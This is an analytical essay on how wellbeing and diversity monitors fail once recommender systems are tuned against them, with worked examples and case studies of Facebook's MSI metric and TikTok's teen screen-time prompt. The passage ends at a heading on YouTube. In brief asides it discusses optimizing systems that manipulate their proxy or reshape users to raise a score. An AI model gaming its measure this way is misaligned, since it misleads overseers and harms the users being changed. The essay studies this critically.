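# When wellbeing and diversity monitors become targets for recommender systems

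## How a monitor's score can rise while users are being changed

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video, or the songs in a suggested playlist. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that recommenders, unlike search engines, usually work without a query. Without one, the software has to predict what each user wants, and the data easiest to use for this is the record of what people clicked on and watched before.

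Platforms and regulators use monitors, which are measurements meant to show whether a recommender system is harming or helping its users. They ask users whether a post was worth their time, estimate how much of a visit was time well spent, or set quotas for the variety of sources in a feed. Problems can arise when operators start tuning the system to do well on a monitor. The score may then rise because users are getting something better, or because the recommender has changed what they like, believe or habitually do. Changing users in this way is called user shaping, even if nobody intended it.

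### How a recommender chooses what to show

A large service holds far more items than its software could examine closely on every visit, so the recommender first gathers a manageable set of candidates, such as recent posts from friends or videos similar to ones the user has finished. A slower, more thorough model then predicts how likely the user is to click, comment on or share each candidate, and how many minutes they would spend viewing it. Such recorded actions are collectively called engagement. Finally, a formula called the ranking objective multiplies each predicted response by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total. Designers set the weights by how strong a sign of value they take each action to be, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a September 2020 workshop that included people who run recommenders.

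Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A post that has started a quarrel, with a predicted 20% chance of a click and 5% chance of a comment, scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A friend's holiday photo, with chances of 15% and 2%, scores 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, so it ranks below the quarrel.

Predicted survey answers can be added to the same sum. Only a small fraction of users answer surveys, so engineers train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict everyone else's. Partnership on AI describes these predictions as one more signal to weigh against predicted clicks and likes. Suppose the survey question is whether the post was worth your time, and a predicted yes has weight 2. If the model gives the quarrel a 30% chance of a yes and the photograph 60%, the totals become 1.3 and 1.55, and the photograph moves to the top. This is the hopeful case for using survey scores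 in ranking, and what follows does not rule it out.

Operators set the weights by trial and error. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and compares results such as engagement, survey answers and retention (whether people come back, for example the next day). If the new version does better on the measures the operator cares about, the operator launches it and starts the next test from there. A recommender that has run for some years is the product of a long series of these decisions.

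### When a monitor becomes a target

A measurement becomes a target when someone rewards the system, or the team that tunes it, for improving the score. A survey question used as a monitor can become a target in two ways, even if its wording stays the same.

A monitor becomes a target most directly when it is added to the ranking objective. Once predicted survey answers carry weight in the formula, the software uses them to sort every feed. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) observe that training a machine-learning model means optimizing a performance measure, so any measure in the training objective is a target by definition. A prominent example is Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric, which brought a wellbeing idea into the ranking objective.

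The other route is through staff decisions. The survey is not in the formula, but researchers report the average answer for each A/B test, and managers launch the versions that raise it. Fifty such launches select for a high score as putting the survey in the formula would, only more slowly. The operator can still truthfully say that its algorithm does not use the survey, so anyone checking whether a monitor is still independent has to look at how the company decides what to launch as well as at the code.

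### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general problem predates recommender systems. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation set targets for monetary quantities that had shown a stable relation to it. In most cases, as Thomas and Uminsky recount, the relation then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The version most people quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

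Neither sentence explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relation between a goal and the measure used as its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A team tests twenty versions of a feed that are in truth equally good, launches the one with the best survey average, and sees the gain vanish the following month.
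- *Extremal.* The proxy tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and optimization pushes the system out of that range. Among people who watch up to an hour a day, those who watch longer may well be more satisfied; a recommender tuned on that pattern takes some of them to five hours, where it no longer holds.
- *Causal.* The action that raises the proxy bypasses or breaks whatever connected it to the goal. People who exchange comments with friends feel less lonely, so the recommender promotes posts that attract comments, and the additional comments turn out to be arguments between strangers.
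- *Adversarial.* Someone with other goals exploits the measure. Sellers of fake clicks and fake followers, whom Thomas and Uminsky describe as having whole marketplaces to themselves, push their customers' items up the ranking.

The regressional kind is the mildest, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every inexact measure. Its size is often easy to calculate. If sampling error moves each version's survey average by about 0.05 points, the highest-scoring of twenty identical versions will on average score about 0.09 points too high, so a team that launches versions based on gains of that size is mostly responding to noise.

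*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it. People who want a high prediction can then alter their own data, at a cost that grows with the square of the alteration. Each person alters an input by β/c, where β is the input's weight in the formula and c sets how costly alteration is. The formula multiplies that alteration by β again, which inflates the prediction by β²/c, so doubling a weight quadruples the distortion. If makers of posts respond to a recommender in the same way, a heavy weight on comments will draw disproportionately many posts that beg for comments.

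*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, optimization can become counterproductive. Turning a monitor into a target therefore does not necessarily harm what it was meant to protect, and whether it has done so needs to be checked case by case.

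User shaping best fits the causal kind of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many in one area that they alter the wind. The model was correct until the regulator acted on it. A survey of users can go wrong in the same way, and unlike in most accounts of Goodhart's law, nobody has to cheat. Users answer honestly and engineers report the average honestly, but the average no longer means what it did because the people answering have changed.

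A recommender that had learned to pick feeds because they make users easier to please would be harder to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimizing models against a learned score, uses "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates its proxy, which might describe such a recommender. The category boundaries are also open to dispute. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, calls the adversarial category too broad to be of much use and doubts that the original law was about the regressional kind. The remedies are easier to tell apart than the categories, since a larger survey reduces regressional error but does nothing about respondents whom the recommender has changed.

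### What goes into an average score

The mechanism fits in one line. Sort users into types by their current tastes, and write p_k for the share of users who belong to type k. Write r_k(x) for the rating that users of type k give to feed x. The average score is then

S(x, p) = Σ_k p_k · r_k(x)

The recommender chooses what users see, x. What they see today affects what they like next month, so the recommender also changes their preferences, p. Tuning it for a higher monitor score, S, therefore rewards changes in either x or p that raise S.

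Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers routinely leave out a recommender's effect on its users, and that common designs treat a viewer's preferences as fixed. In their first example, a small model of boredom, watch time equals the quality of the video multiplied by the viewer's attention span. The attention span at each step is half its previous value plus the quality of the video just shown. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then rises to 2 and stays there, the first better video gets a watch time of 4. After that, attention climbs towards 4 and watch time towards 8, although the videos get no better. Of the total rise of 6 in watch time, 2 comes from showing better videos to an unchanged viewer and 4 comes from the change in the viewer. A longer attention span is a pleasant change,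 but an analyst who credited the whole rise to the videos would overstate their contribution threefold.

Changing users' beliefs can raise the measure, just as changing their attention can. In 2012 Google took hours of viewing as a sign that YouTube's viewers were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, later said that this favoured conspiracy videos, because a viewer persuaded that the rest of the media is lying keeps watching YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky report his account without data to test it, so it is best read as a hypothesis, but the mechanism he describes is the one in the formula, where a change in p raises the measure.

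There is a further way for the score to move, in which neither the feed nor anyone's taste need change. An operator hears only from those who answer, and some sorts of people answer more readily than others, a bias that Partnership on AI lists among the main problems with surveys. If a_k is the share of type k that responds, the published figure is

S_obs = Σ_k p_k · a_k · r_k(x) / Σ_k p_k · a_k

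and it rises when dissatisfied people stop answering or leave the service. A change in what counts has a similar effect. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals put stretchers in hallways and classified them as beds. Official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours; when surveyors asked the patients, 69% said so. Thomas and Uminsky take the case from a study of the English health service, and the useful part of it for present purposes is the second number. The gap came to light because someone outside the target system had put the question to the patients.

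### A worked example

Suppose a service has two types of user and can show either a calm feed or one full of outrage. Type A users rate the calm feed 4 out of 5 and the outrage feed 2. Type B users rate the calm feed 3 and the outrage feed 4. At the start, 80% of users are type A. The operator switches everyone from the calm feed to the outrage feed, perhaps because outrage gets more clicks, and after some months of exposure 95% of users are type B.

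| Who rates the feed | Calm feed | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4 | 2 |
| Type B | 3 | 4 |
| Original users (80% A, 20% B) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Users after exposure (5% A, 95% B) | 3.05 | 3.9 |

The monitor stood at 3.8 before the switch (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) and stands at 3.9 afterwards (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4). On a dashboard this is a small improvement. The figure missing from the dashboard is 2.4, the average the original users would have given the new feed (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4). With it, the change of +0.1 splits into two parts:

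- content: 2.4 − 3.8 = −1.4, the effect of the new feed on users as they were;
- changed users: 3.9 − 2.4 = +1.5, the effect of exposure on how users rate that feed.

A large loss and a slightly larger gain from user shaping almost cancel, and the monitor shows only the remainder.

An ordinary control group cannot separate the effect of the new feed from the effect of changes in the users. Suppose the operator had kept a random set of users, called a holdout group, on the calm feed throughout. They would still rate their feed 3.8, the others would rate theirs 3.9, and the comparison would again show +0.1. The operator could separate the two effects by also showing the holdout group the outrage feed, too briefly to alter anyone's taste, and asking for a rating. They would give it 2.4. Both groups would then have rated the same feed, so the difference of 1.5 must come from what exposure did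 to the users, provided that the groups were alike to begin with and that the same share of each type of user responds in both.

That last condition matters because the score can rise even if exposure changes nobody. If type A users are so disgusted with the new feed that only one in 76 still answers the survey, while every type B user does, then 95% of respondents are type B and the published score is again 3.9. To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to follow the same people over time and count those who stop answering or leave.

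The result of an A/B test also depends on its length. In the first days, the outrage feed scores 2.4 against the calm feed's 3.8. When two thirds of the outrage feed's users have become type B, those users would rate both feeds 3.33 on average, but the outrage feed overtakes the calm feed's 3.8 only near the end. A short test would therefore reject the switch to the outrage feed, while a long enough test would approve it. Operators often have good reason to prefer long tests, since some benefits take time to appear, but a long test also allows time for user shaping to raise the score. Similarly, a recommender that maximizes each day's ratings would return to the calm feed at once, while one that maximizes ratings over a long enough period could gain by keeping the outrage feed despite the initial drop. Researchers have produced this behaviour in simulation.

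### Which users should be the judges

The split of −1.4 and +1.5 uses the original users' ratings to judge the new feed. The arithmetic works equally well with the ratings of users as they are now, but the change in content then counts as a gain instead of a loss. These users would rate the old calm feed at 3.05, so the move to outrage is a gain of 0.85 for them. The change in users, measured on the old feed, is a loss of 0.75, and the two parts again add up to +0.1.

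A change in taste is not in itself a harm. If the first feed were pop songs and the second were string quartets, the same numbers in the table would describe people who disliked quartets at first and came to like them, and few would say they had been harmed. Education often works this way. Stray and colleagues mention that a recommender could help a user with education, and they note that people's values keep evolving. A rule against any change in users would forbid this kind of learning too. It would also treat users' tastes in the first week as untouched, though earlier feeds had probably helped to form them.

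The choice of comparison point therefore needs a defence, which will differ from case to case. For the outrage feed, a fair argument for using the original users' ratings is that the operator imposed the switch on those users, and by their own ratings they would have refused it. The same argument counts against the quartets, unless the listeners had asked for help in broadening their taste, as students do when they enrol in a course. Another approach is to look for effects that don't depend on the ratings. Someone who has learned something can usually do something new, such as follow a harder piece or explain it to a friend. If months of outrage leave a person sleeping worse and quarrelling more, those effects can also be measured, and they still count as harm even if the person has grown fond of the feed.

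## Wellbeing metrics at Facebook and TikTok

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a new goal for the News Feed, the scroll of posts that users see when they open Facebook. Its developers would shift from helping users find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and relatives, because research suggested that such contact was good for people. The history of this metric is unusually well documented because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the US Congress a large collection of internal documents, known as the Facebook Papers, many of which journalists have since published.

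### Wellbeing research and falling engagement

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a blog post from the month before the announcement, reviews research on social media and wellbeing and describes how the company's researchers work with its product teams. Facebook's argument depended on a distinction between active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts, which could do people good, and passive use, merely watching other people's lives, which could make them feel worse. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, quotes outside researchers with a similar view. They linked passive use to envy and, where active use was associated with higher wellbeing, attributed this to stronger feelings of connection.

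Those findings describe people who chose to talk to their friends. They don't show whether a feed designed to prompt more comments would make anyone happier, and Stray calls the link between the new metric and wellbeing theoretical.

Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had for years surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere, and had designed its systems to match their answers. Stray used such public statements to reconstruct a system in which the panel's answers trained a model whose predictions the News Feed used to order posts. He points out that users supplied the data for the metric but had no say in choosing it.

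A meaningful interaction is hard to recognise from the outside. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues analysed descriptions of a recent social interaction from more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A platform's records can show that one person sent another a long reply, but its length doesn't reveal whether it consoled or humiliated the recipient.

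Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Users had been posting less of their own material for years, and staff feared they would eventually leave. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly drew up the MSI plan that December in response. A data scientist recalled in a 2020 memo that the teams never really worked out why engagement had fallen, though they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends.

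An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two aims are compatible as long as happier users comment more. But a metric built largely from comments and reshares rises whenever people comment and reshare more, whatever the cause, so it could confirm that Facebook had met its commercial aim without showing whether it had met its ethical one.

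### How an argument outscores a quiet post

According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook assigned points to each kind of response. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face), a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, a message, a fuller reshare or an RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the two people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

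To see what these weights do, suppose 200 people see each of two posts. In one, a man shows the bookshelf he has just built. In the other, a woman says that people who let their dogs off the lead are selfish.

| Response | Points each | Bookshelf | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Reaction | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Reshare with added text | 30 | 0 | 2 |
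| **People who responded** | | **72** | **36** |
| **Total points** | | **170** | **506** |

The post about dogs gets responses from half as many people but earns three times the points. Its twelve comments account for 360 of them. The multipliers could reverse the order if all the bookshelf's admirers were friends and all the dog owners were strangers, but an interaction between friends would have to count about three times as much as one between strangers. The multiplier also applies if the woman's friends argue with her.

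Giving comments a high weight is defensible, because writing one takes more effort than tapping a like, and effort is some evidence that a person cares. But it is poor evidence of whether they are enjoying themselves, and an insult gets the same 30 points in the table as a kind comment of the same length. A weight that high also encourages people who want their posts to rank well to focus on provoking comments, as Hennessy and Goodhart's model would predict.

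### What the metric and the surveys recorded

The change worked by the company's main measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The steep decline in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

The drop in time spent is easily confused with a larger, better-known figure. Facebook told investors that it had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, roughly 5%, to make sure that people's time was well spent. Stray notes that this estimate concerned a related change to Facebook's video product in the last quarter of 2017, so it does not measure the effect of the January 2018 change to the News Feed.

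In surveys during the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages and do not quote the questions, so the size of the decline is unknown. But according to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from giving extra weight to comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

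The surveys were informative because they were not part of the point system. If Facebook had judged the change by MSI alone, it would have seen its target hold up better than before and had little reason to look further. The patient surveys in English emergency departments were useful for the same reason.

### Publishers and political parties adapt

People who relied on Facebook for an audience soon worked out what the new formula favoured. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much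 as 480,000 likes before any multiplier was applied. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects" on news and politics. Other internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

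Political parties raised similar concerns with Facebook. In April 2019 two of the company's researchers reported that the social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change in the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

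These are the parties' own accounts, and a party criticised for its tone would have a motive to blame Facebook. The Polish figure is also one team's estimate, and nobody appears to have checked it by counting posts. Still, 80% negative is an unflattering figure for a party to volunteer, and publishers and politicians in several countries described the same incentive. Together, these accounts are fairly good evidence that people who post for a living adapted to the metric. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weaker evidence, because those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017, which could have made political debate more hostile without any change to the News Feed.

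In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, much of this failure is adversarial. But part of it would have happened even if publishers and parties had not changed what they posted, because the feed would still have moved the angriest posts up.

### Downstream MSI and the limits of revision

One part of the formula, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. In an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that you will write a significant comment on a post. At 30 points per significant comment, that adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points to the post's score. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that you will reshare it, and that your reshare would lead to ten significant comments among people you may never have met. Those predicted comments add 0.01 × 10 × 30 = 3 points, five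 times as much as your own. A post could therefore rank highly in your feed mainly because of what strangers would do with it after you reshared it.

In tests, weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but did not think the company could apply it widely. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

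Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a proxy for its users' wellbeing. Now, when staff proposed a remedy for harm they had traced partly to MSI, the company sought to protect the metric. MSI had become a target in both ways a monitor can, because engineers had built it into the ranking objective and managers used it to decide what to launch.

Facebook did revise the metric in other ways. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* catalogues internal documents, including notices of changes to MSI in 2020 that were meant to make it capture more meaningful or useful posts and comments. In other documents, staff describe a test of reducing the influence of angry reactions and debate whether a comment consisting of a sticker (a ready-made picture) deserves so much weight. One note describes a plan to stop counting engagement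 bait, bullying and excessive commenting towards the metric, which implies that they had counted until then.

Each of these revisions addresses one way in which the score no longer served its purpose. Such repairs can be worthwhile, but they also show how much the metric depended on someone noticing the next failure. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw content ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

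### Whether ordinary users changed

There is much less evidence on whether MSI changed users' tastes, and the summer surveys, if anything, suggest that it did not. In the worked example of the calm feed and the outrage feed, the monitor recovered because users came to like what they were getting. At Facebook, many users said that their feeds had got worse, as one would expect if the content had changed but their tastes had not. User surveys also prompted the company to try to show less political material in 2021, so many people still wanted less of it. The surveys may have reached different people and asked different questions, so they are only weak evidence that tastes stayed the same.

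Facebook had some of what it needed for a better test. Two documents in Cameron and colleagues' catalogue concern an experiment that the company ran after adjusting MSI in mid-2018, to see how users responded overall. One is titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" and the other describes a comment-level survey. An obvious weakness of the summer results is that people's opinion of Facebook may fall for reasons unconnected with the News Feed. A holdout survey can address this, because if users in the holdout group are just as dissatisfied, the new ranking is probably not to blame. A comment-level survey asks about particular comments, so it can show whether a revised metric gives more credit to the comments that people value. The catalogue describes the purpose of the two studies but not their results.

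A clear result from the holdout would not show whether exposure had changed anyone's tastes unless Facebook had also shown both groups the same feed for a time. The slower decline in comments does not establish a change of habit either. People may comment more simply because the feed contains more posts that invite comments, and comment less again once those posts disappear.

One Facebook employee argued that ranking had changed users' behaviour, in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues summarise. The employee accepted that people prefer ranked feeds and use Facebook less when the company switches ranking off. But good ranking also hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common, so users have little reason to refuse friend requests from weak acquaintances. Over time, the employee suggested, friending someone comes to mean that they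 might one day share something interesting, rather than that you care about them. People with hundreds of such friends then share less about their personal lives. This would be user shaping in the full sense, because it is a lasting change in habit, and it would help to explain the long decline in personal posts that MSI was supposed to reverse. But the argument concerns ranking in general, which predated MSI. No experiment supported it, and colleagues disagreed in the comments.

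Facebook's own researchers had found that publishers and parties made their posts angrier to suit the formula, but the company's public reply addressed a much larger claim. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who added that research had found some partisan divisions growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. On the evidence above, he is right that nobody has shown that the ranking change divided a society. Backstrom came closer to conceding the researchers' point when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that the company has a team to track down such cases and limit the damage.

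### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's best-documented wellbeing measure did not change how it ranked videos. In March 2023 the company introduced what it called a daily screen-time limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), filed in one of many suits that US states have brought against TikTok, a message then tells the teenager to close the app or enter the passcode 1234, which the message supplies. The only button is a large red one for returning to TikTok. Once the user enters the code, the prompt does not return that day. Users can also set the prompt to appear after anywhere from 40 minutes to two hours, or turn it off. Massachusetts says TikTok decided against having users choose their own code because remembering it would create too much "friction".

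TikTok measured the prompt's effect in an A/B test. Teenagers' average time on the app fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a reduction of 1.4%. Those figures come from KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press report on a complaint that Kentucky filed in October 2024. Kentucky's attorney general had accidentally revealed the redacted passages, and a judge sealed the complaint after journalists had seen it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts and the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) describe the same internal study of March 2023. Massachusetts calls the effect negligible, and Hawai‘i's lawyers write that the prompts had almost no impact. Both states' filings redact the number of minutes, so the exact figures rest on what reporters read in Kentucky's complaint.

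An average saving of a minute and a half could hide a larger benefit for a few people. The average would be the same if the prompt saved one teenager in ten 15 minutes and did nothing for the rest. The states' filings don't break the figure down this way, but TikTok's own user research, as Massachusetts quotes it, offers little support for this reading. Users told the company that the prompts were easy to bypass, and asked for harder passcodes and a wait before they could go on watching.

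### How TikTok judged success

In a January 2023 presentation, two months before the prompt launched, TikTok staff listed three measures of success for it. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Massachusetts and Kentucky both allege that reducing teenagers' screen time was not on the list.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to monitor screen time to keep it from falling too far, and that it would "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have reduced their average from 108.5 minutes a day to about 98. If the limit had kept everyone under 18 to 60 minutes a day or less, the average would have fallen by about 45% or more, over four times the company's threshold.

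TikTok set similar conditions for other tools. Massachusetts quotes a September 2021 document that sought approval for a screen-time dashboard, which shows users how long they have spent on TikTok. Staff set a maximum fall of 5% in the time minors spent on the app, but did not expect a significant fall because the dashboard only made users more aware. They later analysed the company's time-management tools, found no effect on retention, and recorded that the tools had met expectations. They attributed the lack of effect on minors to young people's limited ability to control their screen time. Another test found no statistically significant decrease in time spent among users who had switched on a feature that sent them a weekly summary. A manager wrote that the tools' "goal is not to reduce the time spent", and named daily users and retention as the metrics they should improve.

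Companies often decide before an A/B test how far certain measures may fall before someone must review the results, so a limit on losses is not in itself a sign of bad faith. TikTok could also argue that wellbeing does not rise with every minute spent away from an app, so a tool that informs users and leaves the choice to them may be better than one that locks them out. This would be a good defence of the dashboard but a weaker one of the prompt, which TikTok advertised to parents as an automatic daily limit without explaining how easily a teenager could dismiss it.

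The company also had evidence that many users wanted to cut down. In February 2020 it asked more than 2,300 of them how strongly they agreed, on a scale up to 5, that they spent too much time on TikTok. According to the State of Hawai‘i, the average answer was 4.0. TikTok could have used that question to monitor the prompt, with another survey after the launch to see whether teenagers felt more in control. Stricter designs were also available. On Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, their parent company ByteDance limits some minors to 40 minutes a day and can impose a five-second pause between videos on people who have been watching for a long time. According to Massachusetts, TikTok wrote in internal documents that those restrictions helped teenagers and heavy users control extreme use.

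Facebook pursued MSI in earnest, although it was a poor measure of wellbeing. The TikTok prompt, by contrast, was meant to reassure parents and legislators by showing them that a limit existed. If a company tunes such a tool for public trust, trust can rise without any change in how teenagers spend their evenings. TikTok also presented its Refresh feature as a way to get a fresh set of recommendations, but after 200 videos the system went back to using the viewer's earlier history. Massachusetts alleges that employees had to work out how to offer a reset with limited adoption "by design" while credibly telling critics that the company was addressing their concerns.

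### What TikTok's recommender was for

TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, denied in an April 2023 TED talk that the company tries to maximize the time people spend on the platform. He added that a healthy relationship between customers and a product is also best commercially. The State of Hawai‘i counters with an internal presentation for new staff in which the recommendation system's goals include increasing how long people spend on the platform and how often they engage with it. The state also cites an internal guide, first reported by the New York Times in 2021, according to which TikTok pursued more daily users by optimizing for retention and time spent.

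Zuckerberg similarly told Congress that increasing the time people spend on their feeds had never been Facebook's goal. Cameron and colleagues contrast this with the company's warnings to investors that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue. The MSI episode supports his narrow claim about time spent, since Facebook accepted a fall in it. But the company was reluctant to lose interactions, or the daily users they seemed to bring back.

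TikTok's internal goals also included getting users to form habits. In staff presentations that Hawai‘i quotes, the goal is for new users to reach a "habit moment" in their first week, after which they become highly active and start coming back regularly. Kentucky's complaint, as KSL reports, puts that moment at 260 videos, which would take less than 35 minutes at eight seconds each. TikTok appears to have wanted a lasting change in its users' behaviour and to have tracked progress towards it. But the number does not establish that watching 260 videos creates the habit, because people who already enjoy TikTok will reach it sooner and would probably return more often anyway. To test whether the viewing itself creates the habit, the company would have to give some new users a feed that slowed them down and see whether they came back less in later months.

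All of this comes from legal complaints, and plaintiffs choose the passages that help their case. TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said that Kentucky's complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. He pointed to TikTok's voluntary safeguards, such as the default screen-time limits and accounts that are private by default for users under 16. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Accused by States of Features Addicting, Harming Kids* reports the same defence against the other states' suits. Some of the quoted remarks may well read differently in full. That is less likely for the list of success measures and the 10% threshold, which are specific enough that TikTok could refute them by releasing the presentation. The litigation has continued, and Florida filed its own complaint in 2026.

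## Survey scores used to rank videos at YouTube and Meta

Facebook could learn of problems with its new ranking formula from the surveys it ran in the summer of 2018 because the formula did not use them. YouTube and Facebook's parent company, Meta, also use surveys in the formulas that rank their videos. The argument for doing so is that clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what people value, so platforms should ask them. But once a ranking favours videos that people are likely to rate highly, a rise in the average rating is no longer independent evidence that the ranking is good for them.

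### From a few answers to a score for every video

Platforms across the industry use much the same method. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using "item-level" surveys, which ask about one post or video rather than the whole service.

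The platform starts by asking a small random sample of viewers about a video. Random selection means the survey can reach any user, whereas a small fraction of users often accounts for most likes and comments, and on most platforms only a few per cent use controls such as "see less like this". The answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the respondent angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and YouTube has at times used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gives viewers more room to distinguish between videos they liked.

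Many users ignore the survey question, so engineers estimate from each user's records how likely that user was to answer, and give more weight to answers from users who were less likely to respond. If new users answer 2% of the time and long-standing users 10%, each new user's answer counts five times as much. This corrects for differences the platform has on record, such as age, country and activity, but not for mood. Suppose 1,000 pleased users and 1,000 fed-up users have identical records, and 100 of the pleased users answer but only 20 of the fed-up ones. Even after weighting, the survey will show that 83% of users are pleased, when the true figure is 50%.

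Next, engineers train the model that predicts everyone else's answers. These predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation.

A weak prediction can still be useful when there are many videos to rank. Suppose the system picks the best of 100 candidates, and predictions and survey answers both follow a bell curve. A perfect model would find a video about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between predictions and answers is only 0.2, the chosen video will on average be 0.5 standard deviations above it, a fifth of the possible gain. This shortfall is the mild, regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Systematic errors are more worrying, because if a model overrates one kind of video, the ranking will favor that kind. Several platforms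 said that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

Finally, the operator gives the predicted answer a weight in the ranking objective and runs an A/B test. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "maximizing" a measure can mean four things at a platform: including it in the ranking formula, using it to decide whether to launch a change (usually after one or two weeks), making it a team's goal for the next six to twelve months, or making it a goal for the whole company. A company can therefore include a survey score in the formula while using retention to decide what to launch and which survey questions to keep.

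### Valued watchtime at YouTube

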